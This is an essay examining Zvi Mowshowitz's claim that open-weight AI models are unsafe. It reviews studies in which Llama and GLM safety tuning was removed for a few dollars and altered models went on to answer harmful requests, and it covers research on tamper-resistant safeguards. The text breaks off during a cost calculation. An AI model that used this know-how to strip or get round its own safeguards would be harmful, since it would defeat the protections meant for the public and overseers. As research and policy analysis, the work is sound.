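# "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This": Zvi Mowshowitz's claim about open AI models

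## What the heading says and where it came from

"Open weights are unsafe and nothing can fix this" is a section heading that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has used since 2023, with slight changes in wording, to argue against publishing the most capable AI models. Mowshowitz writes long weekly roundups of AI news and posts them on Substack, a newsletter platform, and on LessWrong, a forum long interested in the risks of advanced AI. He also discusses subjects other than AI, and most of the questions in Greenberg's (2023) podcast interview with him, *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit*, concerned institutions and human behaviour.

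The heading claims that open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. A person can accept either claim without the other. Both depend on how developers build and distribute language models.

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Such a model is called open-weight, though the developer often keeps its training data and code private. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor what they do and withdraw access. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (July 2024), Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who said that OpenAI can shut down a customer's plainly malicious version of its GPT-4o model, but Meta cannot do the same with its open-weight Llama.

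The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions and, in safety tuning, refuse harmful requests. Safety tuning mostly changes which requests the model will answer. The knowledge behind a refused answer stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove the refusals.

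Researchers track the effect through the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a safeguard withstands before the blocked behaviour or ability returns, and circumvention cost is the money needed to remove the safeguard and recover what it blocked. The relevant measure of harm is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, web search and other tools. The other three don't measure harm, and releasing a weak model may add almost no marginal risk even if its safeguard is worthless.

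### Mistral 7B and a "law"

The heading dates back at least to AI #32, Mowshowitz's roundup of early October 2023, where it read "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This". The French company Mistral had just released Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model with about seven billion weights. After trying it for twenty minutes, the researcher Paul Röttger wrote on Twitter that he was "shocked by how unsafe it is", since it readily answered even very malicious instructions. He said he was excited about open models and acknowledged that plenty of explicitly "uncensored" ones gave similar answers. But he objected that Mistral had presented its model as a mainstream alternative to Llama without evaluating its safety, or at least without publishing the results. He wanted minimum standards for large organisations that release chat models.

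Some of the people who replied to Röttger were delighted, and one welcomed a model "without a lobotomy". The technology writer Jon Stokes raised the marginal-risk objection, asking how a model could be dangerous when anyone could find the dangerous information on Google. Mowshowitz did not answer Stokes directly. He argued from the delighted replies that if people actively want an unsafe model and a developer gives them a safe one, they will fine-tune it into an unsafe one.

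He derived from this what he called the "Law of Imminent Unsafety of Open Source AI", under which anyone who releases an open model is also releasing, within two days, an "aligned-only-to-the-user" version that does whatever its user asks. He offered no measurement for the two days, so the figure is best taken as a rule of thumb. One skilled person can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else to download. Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards at MIT, puts the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000 in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

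If the law holds, safety tuning does little to stop someone determined to misuse Mistral's model. Mowshowitz therefore gave the company "minus ten million" for making open source frontier models and "ten out of ten for style", because it had not pretended that its model was safe. He also thought an untouched model gave researchers a cleaner baseline than one that somebody had made partly safe and somebody else had made unsafe again.

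Röttger's complaint holds up better against this than the joke suggests, because he and Mowshowitz had different users in mind. The law concerns people who don't want to stay safe, but most people never tamper with a model, and a business that builds a product on one usually wants it to work safely. Mowshowitz acknowledged this in his post on Llama 3.1, where he wrote that a company serving the model to customers can add the standard protections and that Meta's filtering tools are useful to people who want to stay safe.

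A LessWrong reader raised a different objection over Llama 2, arguing that it was misleading to talk about "removing" safety measures because Meta had published an unguarded base model alongside the tuned one. Another replied that the tuned models were arguably more dangerous because they were easier to direct towards a specific goal. The first reader's point is fair, but it supports Mowshowitz's conclusion, since with a published base model nobody has to wait even two days for an unguarded version. When he discussed Llama 3.1 the following year, Mowshowitz himself pointed out that its base model was also available.

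### Why openness matters, on his account

AI #32 also contains a fuller version of the argument, in reply to a report on the risks and benefits of open-sourcing AI by Elizabeth Seger of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and many co-authors. Mowshowitz found the report too narrow because, he wrote, it covered misuse by people but never the loss of human control over AI. Justin Bullock, who had praised the report as balanced, asked how much of the danger comes from openness and how much from the model existing at all, and how anyone could enforce a restriction.

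Mowshowitz made three claims about why open weights are dangerous, and they rest on quite different kinds of evidence. He held that safeguards do not constrain anyone who has the weights, that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that competition pushes people to alter a model in whatever way helps them win.

Experiments can test whether safeguards work, and experiments on Llama models have measured how much money it takes to remove them. There is little need to test whether a release is permanent, because nobody can delete copies from other people's computers. If a closed model turns out to have an ability its developer did not anticipate, the developer can restrict the model or switch it off, but can't do either to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

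Mowshowitz later extended the argument in *On DeepSeek's r1*, a January 2025 post about a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek had built r1 on top of its earlier model v3, whose training cost about six million dollars in computing. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, estimated that the step from v3 to r1 cost another two to three million, and Mowshowitz thought this reasonable. On those figures, a developer who publishes a strong base model has more or less published the reasoning model as well, since many organisations could afford the conversion. A safety test of the model on release day would miss this. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about Meta's tests of Llama 3.1, which he thought were informative only if the testers had a version with the safeguards off and, ideally, the chance to strengthen it.

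The claim about competition is the most ambitious and has the least evidence behind it. In the r1 post, Mowshowitz argues that once a sufficiently capable model is available to all, anyone who keeps a human in charge of decisions will lose ground to those who let the AI decide. People would therefore hand over more and more decisions, and they would give their AIs greater freedom because freer AIs pursue their goals more efficiently. The AIs would end up competing for resources and for copies of themselves, and humans would lose control although nobody intended it. This argument concerns incentives at a level of ability that r1, by Mowshowitz's own account, had not reached. Makers of closed models also face competitive pressure, but openness would put more actors under that pressure and make it harder to relieve. A government can impose rules on a handful of companies, but he wrote that no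 "reasonable choke points" would remain after a release.

Mowshowitz conceded in AI #32 that enforcement would be neither cheap nor easy. He took some comfort in the fact that, as far as he knew, no important model had leaked to the public, even though the companies' security fell well short of military grade. That excludes the first Llama, whose weights appeared on the message board 4chan after Meta had shared them with selected users. Mowshowitz does not regard that leak as a security failure, and called it the inevitable result of how Meta had chosen to release the model.

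### Two readings of "nothing can fix this"

"Nothing Can Fix This" could mean that no existing method keeps an open-weight model safe against someone determined to misuse it, or, more strongly, that no method ever could.

Mowshowitz has supported both a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. In *On DeepSeek's r1* he said only that none of "our known alignment techniques" work once a model's weights are open. He also urged researchers to look for solutions compatible with "as open a situation as possible", which suggests he did not think the search was hopeless. The table of contents of *AI #63* (May 2024) follows the heading with "Unless, maybe? Hmm.", a response to Sophon, a proposed method for making models resist fine-tuning. By 2026 he was firmer. In *AI #179 Part 2* he dismissed the option of making open models safe despite dangerous abilities as "not possible", citing his own heading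 as the reason.

Some specialists accept the weak reading without accepting the strong one. Casper reports that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and he works on building deeper ones. In March 2026, he and many co-authors from universities, research groups and the UK AI Security Institute published the journal paper *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. It describes open-weight models much as Mowshowitz does, as modifiable, unmonitored and impossible to take back, but treats the lack of good safeguards as a set of open technical problems.

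The strong reading would need an argument from principle, and the simplest is that no safeguard inside the weights can be absolute, because whoever holds them can change them at will and, with enough data and computing power, could repeat everything the original developer did. But someone with those resources could also train a dangerous model from nothing, without needing the release. The more useful question is whether circumventing a safeguard can be made to cost nearly as much as getting the same ability some other way. If it can, the safeguard does most of what anyone could ask of it, even though it can be broken.

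In AI #32, Mowshowitz wrote that the only meaningful safety is never to make the model capable in the first place. He meant this as a warning about release, but as engineering advice it suggests leaving particular dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, so that there is no hidden ability for fine-tuning to restore.

Neither reading covers remedies outside the model. Society might patch its software or prepare for misuse in other ways, and in the r1 post Mowshowitz discusses the hope that defenders with better AI will hold off attackers with worse AI. He doubts that defenders would keep that lead, but that doubt is about the balance between attack and defence, which experiments on safeguards will not settle.

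### How the wording changed

The argument is older than the heading. *AI #27* (2023), five issues before the Mistral roundup, has no section by that name, but it has one called "Llama No One Stopping This", on Meta's plans to keep releasing its models. Elsewhere in that issue, Mowshowitz discusses deepfake pornography. A society that wants to prevent it can forbid open image generators, or permit them and inspect everyone's private data. Otherwise it must accept that people will make such images in private and punish the occasional offender it happens to catch. The later sections use the same reasoning, that a society which gives up control when a model is released must either impose more intrusive controls elsewhere or go without. In *AI #32* he introduced his law as a "reminder", with "In case you missed it" beside the heading in the table of contents, so he evidently considered the point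 an old one.

After that the heading recurred, but not every week. *AI #61* (2024) does not have it, although Meta had released two versions of Llama 3 that week. The heading returned in *AI #63*, appeared in the r1 post, and was still in use in the summer of 2026.

The first part of the heading to change was "open source". By early 2024 people on LessWrong were quoting the phrase as "Open Model Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", and from AI #63 onwards the wording was usually just "open weights". The newer term is more accurate, because open-source software comes with the code from which others can rebuild it, whereas a company that publishes only weights withholds much of what others would need to rebuild the model. Mowshowitz made this distinction when he called Meta "an open weights AI company". His claim stayed the same, since in AI #32 he had already defined open source as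 giving others the weights, whatever the licence.

The new term weakened a comparison that favours open release. Defenders of open release often cite Linux, the open-source operating system, which is secure partly because so many people inspect it. Mowshowitz thinks inspection works for Linux because a flaw mostly hurts the person running it, who therefore has good reason to want it fixed, whereas the user of an AI model may want the behaviour that endangers other people.

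The 2026 version, "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", narrows the claim further. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models, so the heading no longer covers the great majority of open releases. In the section beneath it, Mowshowitz admitted that the level of ability at which openness becomes dangerous "has proven higher than I expected". In 2023 he had deducted his ten million points for "frontier models" over Mistral 7B, which he described in the same passage as not especially powerful. The narrower claim is easier to defend. It is also harder to refute, because he doesn't say where the threshold lies, so any open model that does no harm can be counted as below it.

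### The phrase as shorthand

The phrase was soon being discussed outside the roundups. In a LessWrong thread in early 2024, someone asked why people objected to the release of weights for models such as Llama and Grok, which did not seem to bring more powerful AI any closer. One participant called the heading "a shorter and more convenient way of gesturing to the concern", but added that, taken naively, it feeds the impression that people who worry about AI safety are afraid of today's models, and critics then ridicule them for a view that few of them hold. Other comments in the thread supported this. One commenter did not think misuse of existing public weights was "a huge deal", and wanted developers to state in advance at what point they would stop releasing. Another cared little about any recent release but was very concerned about the policy of treating release as good in itself, since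 that policy would still be in force when the models became dangerous.

Mowshowitz's judgements of particular models fit the charitable interpretation. He put the chance that Llama 3.1 was safe enough at over 99 per cent, and wrote in his post on the release that he was "fine with" it. He worried that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had committed the company to openness without naming any point at which it would stop. He said of r1 that the only known defence was that models were not yet capable enough to cause the worst harms. So "unsafe" in the heading describes where the practice of releasing open weights leads, though readers can't tell this from the heading alone.

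Some people who shared Mowshowitz's fears thought that campaigning against open source was a mistake. One commenter on AI #32 on LessWrong argued that any rule on training large models would also cover Meta and Mistral, so singling out open source would gain little. The commenter added that it would make enemies of a community whose norms had worked well for almost every earlier technology, and whose members would probably change their minds once they saw real misuse. Mowshowitz replied that open models need stricter limits than closed ones, and that applying those limits to the whole industry would be far harder than dealing with open models alone. He also did not expect the community to change its mind, because he thought its members would take each release that passed without catastrophe as further proof that they were right.

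## How cheaply safety tuning comes off Llama models

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B). The largest was then the most capable open-weight model available. Meta published each size as a base model and as a tuned version called Llama 2-Chat, which it worked hard to make refuse harmful requests. Testers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. Meta also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes this work in detail. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) points out that Meta's paper does not cover what happens if somebody fine-tunes the model to undo the work.

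### Why the refusals are shallow

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language to find out what safety tuning changes inside a model. Each input combined a task with an object, because whether a request is dangerous depends on both. Designing a bomb is dangerous, for example, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is not.

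The researchers then compared the weights before and after safety tuning, which changes a block of weights W to W + ΔW. ΔW was small and had almost no effect on how the model processed safe requests. On unsafe requests, it produced a signal almost at right angles to anything W could produce, which separated those requests from the safe ones and led the model to refuse them. When the researchers scaled up ΔW in a weakly tuned model, the model became harder to trick and still handled safe requests as well as before.

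Jain and colleagues also found that the model internally processes a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the refusals, much as it does a safe request. The jailbreak barely triggers the added signal, so the model answers, using knowledge that the tuning left in place.

This suggests that fine-tuning should undo the refusals easily, but that is an inference, since the study concerned prompts and not retraining. The researchers repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with similar results, but for these models they compared Meta's base versions with its chat versions, so the difference includes whatever Meta changed to make the models follow instructions. Still, if refusals are a small addition to a model that otherwise works as before, removing them should be cheap and should leave the model about as capable.

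### The experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish tested both predictions in October 2023. They fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI work, with a budget of less than $200. On an existing set of 520 harmful instructions, the altered 70B model refused five, or about 1 per cent. They thought that set had serious limitations, so they wrote another, with 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. Meta's model refused 744 of these (95 per cent) and the altered one refused five. Adding a category on copyright raised the altered model's refusal rate to 1.9 per cent.

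The fine-tuning did no measurable damage to the model's abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on a test of everyday reasoning went from 0.82 to 0.83. These gains are too small to show that the model improved.

Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak on Meta's unaltered models, which then refused only 35 to 55 per cent of the time. A user could therefore get many harmful answers out of Llama 2-Chat without access to the weights. Access to the weights made the jailbreak almost certain to work, since the altered 7B and 70B models refused nothing when it was used on them.

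In July 2024, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, where Rogers-Smith and Ladish also worked, repeated the exercise on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported that removing the safety tuning took five minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8B model, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70B model. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. The 8B model could also be altered in half an hour on a free online computing service. Scores on standard ability tests again barely changed. The changes to the model fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies of Llama.

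The two 70B figures cover different costs, so they don't show that the price fell eighty-fold in less than a year. The $200 was a ceiling on the whole project, including creating the fine-tuning examples, whereas the $2.50 covers only the rented chip, since Volkov reused examples from the earlier work. Llama 3 is also a different model with its own safety tuning, and the two papers used different test questions and scoring methods. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether Llama 3's safeguards were weaker than Llama 2's.

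Some of the fall in cost is probably real. Volkov credits better algorithms, and estimates that the computing time needed to remove safety tuning fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The exact ratio hardly matters for judging the safeguard, because even $200 would not have deterred anyone with a serious purpose. The lower figure is closer to what a person pays when someone else has already done the preparation.

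### Newer models and outside testers

By 2026, people with no background in AI research could also remove Llama's safeguards. In May, the Financial Times and the safety group Alice tested altered versions of Meta's and Google's models. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, the journalists removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

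The newspaper reported this demonstration without giving refusal rates or saying whether the answers were correct. It adds to the earlier papers by showing that outsiders could remove the safeguards with software anyone could download. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that doing so used to take more knowledge and persistence. Google did not dispute the result, and called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

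The cost can rise with a new model, because models also grow. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in September 2026, reports a test of GLM-5.3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The original model refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. After Anthropic's researchers altered it, it refused 3, 2 and 12 per cent, with no significant loss of ability, as Wright (2026) reported in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*. The work cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200, according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. That is hundreds of times Volkov's figure for Llama 3 70B, but a company or a criminal group could still easily afford it. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre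 hardware, so the altered model costs more to run than a small Llama. Vonk, who generally favours running models on one's own machine, notes that Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The result nevertheless agrees with what Palisade found on much smaller models.

### Two days, or twenty, or ninety minutes

The two days in Mowshowitz's "law" were too short for Llama 3. Volkov found that 20 days passed before anyone published a high-quality altered version of the 70B model, though cruder ones may have come sooner. By Volkov's timings, the safeguard itself could account for less than an hour of that delay. The rest was the time it took a capable person to get round to it.

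The time between a model's release and the removal of its safeguards has since shortened. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the software that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Z.ai said it had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after the launch on 14 August to finish its safety work, which puts their publication at about 28 August. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported that a startup in Palo Alto began offering a commercial model built on GLM-5.3, with many of the safeguards removed, on 31 August, about three days after the weights were published. Mowshowitz's rule of thumb is roughly right for a prominent model in 2026.

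Altered models are also easy to find. Most are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count, from September 2026. Its researchers searched the site for telltale terms in several languages, collected 17,727 candidate pages and used an AI model to sort them. They found 12,360 pages connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 8,164 held compressed copies of altered models that run on cheaper hardware, 547 held blends of several models, and 178 held data for making more altered models. Only 3,471 held original altered models, so treating the total as a number of models overstates it more than threefold. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend such models.

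Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, from 2025, drew on 8,608 pages from the same site, and Casper's figure of 7,000 altered models is well above the number of originals. Weidmann claims that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with his software alone and that users have downloaded them 13 million times. If he is right, either his total includes copies or the September researchers missed many models. Downloads don't measure users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. All of these figures cover models from many developers, not only Llama. Every count of altered models is in the thousands, so someone who wants one seldom has to make it.

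### What a low refusal rate shows

All these experiments count refusals, which doesn't show how capable a model is once it stops refusing. Volkov warns that a model could score as fully unlocked while producing gibberish, because the score records only whether the model tried to reply. Volkov thought the altered Llama 3's harmful answers looked reasonably good, but the paper did not measure their quality. On the first of their two benchmarks, Lermen and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies, which also doesn't measure the quality of an answer.

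The ability tests show that the altered model knows as much as the original and reasons as well, but they are multiple-choice exams and don't measure whether it could guide somebody through making a weapon. In 2023 it very likely could not have done so to much effect. Lermen and colleagues described the scope for misusing the models of the time as limited, and their warning was about later ones.

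For some kinds of harm, the model's competence matters much less. Lermen and colleagues asked their altered model for a newspaper article claiming that cigarettes carry no real health risks. It produced a clumsy piece that began by conceding the risks and then cited studies in support of smoking, including one by a "Dr. John Smith". The article is worthless as science, but propaganda doesn't have to be accurate. Competence also matters less for abusive stories about children, where the text itself is the harm. Refusal rates are a fair measure of safety for these harms, but a poor one for weapons or hacking, where the answer has to work.

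In those fields, a test of refusals should be paired with a test of ability. GLM-5.3 has had both. It turned a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release as too dangerous, succeeded in 56. No comparable result exists for the Llama models of 2023 and 2024. The research group FAR.AI reported in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the difference between a safety-tuned model and the same model without its safeguards often widens as models get larger, as it did in tests on Llama 3. A refusal rate of 1 per cent can therefore imply very different risks in a small model and a large one.

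The LessWrong objection about Llama 2's published base model also applies to these experiments, since Lermen and Rogers-Smith didn't make any knowledge available that wasn't already. Volkov makes the related point that most open-weight models have had no safety tuning.

Jain and colleagues' account of the stages of training supports the reply that tuned models are easier to direct. A model acquires its abilities in the first stage, and learning to follow instructions then lets a user call on those abilities with an ordinary request. Getting a useful answer from a base model takes skill or further training. The altered Llama 2-Chat still followed instructions as Meta had trained it to, and lost only the refusals. So the $200 produced a model that was more convenient to use, which matters a good deal to people with little expertise and much less to a capable team that could teach the base model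 to follow instructions itself.

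## Attempts to build safeguards that survive tampering

In *AI #63*, in May 2024, Mowshowitz questioned his own heading because of Sophon, a method from researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group. He had already dismissed refusals as "a hopeless approach" for open weights. Sophon interested him because the protected model would lack the unwanted ability altogether, and an attacker would struggle to teach the model that ability. He wrote that "you'd have something" if teaching it could be made very hard.

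### Sophon

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) aimed for a protected model that would take at least as many resources to fine-tune for a forbidden task as training a new model from scratch, so that releasing it would give an attacker no help with that task.

Their method alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden task as an attacker would, and measures the copy's errors after each of up to 50 updates. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will go worse. In the other, it trains the model on its permitted task, so that its ordinary ability survives. Over about 800 rounds the software looks for weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

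−(error on the forbidden task after a simulated attack) + μ × (error on the permitted task)

The number μ sets the balance between the two aims. The result should be a model that the small updates of fine-tuning can't change in ways useful to an attacker.

Deng and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten easy categories of photographs and tried to stop it from learning ten different ones. After 20 passes through the new data, an unprotected model reached about 85 per cent accuracy on the new categories, and a model trained from scratch reached 63 per cent. The protected model never got above about 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing, and its accuracy on the original categories fell only from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent.

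Longer training overcame the protection, however. The researchers tried five optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights in response to its errors, and with three of them the protected model slowly began to learn. After another 30 passes, it reached 76 and 79 per cent with two of these, better than training from nothing. One of the two was Adam, the optimiser used in the simulated attacks. Deng and colleagues point out that the attack takes about ten times the effort of training a new model. That still costs very little for a classifier this small.

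The models were tiny, with 10 to 54 million weights, and none handled language. Mowshowitz wanted to see the method tried on "a model worth using". He also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who objected that developers can only block misuses they anticipate, and some become apparent only after release.

Mowshowitz added that blocking particular abilities could make safety tests less informative. Suppose testers check for the three dangerous abilities that are easiest to acquire. An ordinary model that lacks all three probably lacks the harder ones too, but if the developer has blocked those three specifically, testers learn nothing about the rest. He also expected that a sufficiently capable model would eventually work out the missing knowledge from first principles. So he thought the approach suited image generators better, since their developers know exactly what to prevent (pictures of a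 particular celebrity, for example) and the models aren't capable enough to work out what was left out.

Even so, Mowshowitz conceded that more capable models might be safe to release if they could not learn dangerous biology or nuclear physics. Clark predicted that Western companies would also use such techniques to satisfy Chinese censors, and Mowshowitz worried that a developer able to censor an open model would be pressured to do so.

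### TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied training against simulated attacks to language models. They tested their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), on Llama 3 8B.

The method first suppresses the chosen knowledge with an ordinary safeguard, which need not be durable. It then hardens the model over 750 rounds. In each round, the software simulates attacks of 64 steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. It calculates what change would suppress the knowledge further in the attacked copy, then applies that change to the original model. The method takes this shortcut because tracing exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of 64 further steps is impractical. A second objective keeps the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was.

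How well the safeguard works depends largely on how the software measures ignorance. When the researchers rewarded a large error in the attacked copy, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words, worked better and hindered the attacker throughout the attack.

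"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, against up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, the model answered multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25 per cent. On biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent. With earlier safeguards, the score returned to above 60 after the attacks, while with TAR it averaged 35.2. In chemistry and cybersecurity, scores with TAR stayed within four points of guessing.

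The protection also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, which few developers would accept in a product. Some attacks still succeeded, especially those that train a small add-on instead of the whole model. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at blocking dangerous knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64 per cent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against ordinary Llama 3.

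Tamirisa and colleagues claim that their method resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and most of the attacks they tested were about that long. Their paper first appeared in August 2024, and ICLR published it in 2025. Between those dates, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. The final version of the TAR paper cites this work and thanks several of its researchers for discussions.

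### Deep Ignorance

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge in the first place, much as Mowshowitz's remark about never making the model capable would suggest. The researchers, from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on biology relevant to weapons.

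Their filter checks every training document against a list of specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go through a small AI classifier, which removes those it labels as being about the dangerous subject. The process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, including a good deal of harmless biology.

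They then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the weapons-related questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately.

The attackers fine-tuned these models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted the attack, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. They left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because other groups had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also failed to restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid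 the rival safeguards. This matters because businesses routinely adapt models and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

Even careful filtering of the training data cannot stop a model from using dangerous information supplied later. If someone gives the filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model can use it, so a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the dangerous subject, blocked this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds less when it relies on outside documents, since a person could run the same search. That limits the marginal risk, although a model that explains a difficult paper still gives a novice some help.

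Filtering also works only for some harms. Removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably keep a model from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for general tendencies, which a model can pick up anywhere. They also tried training on deliberately false biology to mislead attackers, but this brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

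The models in the experiment were weak even for their size, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore could not test Mowshowitz's objection that a capable model would reconstruct what its developer had withheld.

### Outside tests and larger models

Defences tend to perform better in the papers that introduce them than in other people's tests. In their survey of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. The best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. The two units aren't directly comparable, because one step can use many examples, but they clearly regard the outside results as worse.

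In February 2026, the policy paper *Beyond the Binary* still listed TAR among the promising approaches, while calling such methods early-stage and technically demanding. Three months later, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM on models of one to eight billion weights. Simple attacks that needed few resources raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the defence, the model and the test. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. The study used TAR to protect refusals, which is its weaker application, and did not test Deep Ignorance. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it suppresses harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in the model, which is an argument for filtering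 the training data.

The little evidence available on large models does not favour filtering. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight family that OpenAI released in 2025, whose larger model has about 120 billion weights. They think success may depend on details of the filter, and developers seldom publish how much they removed, so it is unclear whether filtering failed because the model was large or because the filter was poor.

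OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before release to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones and released it. This conclusion concerned the added risk over existing models and did not depend on any safeguard surviving tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

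Better measurement would help. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) proposes monitoring a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it. This matters for safeguards like Sophon, which looked secure after 20 passes but had failed by 50. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still described off-the-shelf safeguards as typically failing across the range of possible modifications, which includes much more than fine-tuning.

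### The price of undoing a safeguard

The number of steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of whether it would deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, because a person equipped to run 100 can run thousands more for very little money. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $200 at roughly $6 an hour per chip.

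The true cost of circumventing the filter could be higher or lower than $200. Undoing the filter by the same means should cost more, because the filtered models withstood most of the tampering that $200 paid for. But the researchers expect that better attacks exist, which could lower the cost. The $200 also excludes the cost of the training text, which the attackers took from an existing research collection. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would make expert labour a bigger obstacle than the price of computing.

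Computing also gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each year chips deliver about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these make costs fall about 4.2-fold a year, if both trends continue. Suppose a developer wants the price of undoing a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years, while society prepares other defences. The price today must then be:

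- at 4.2-fold a year, $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000
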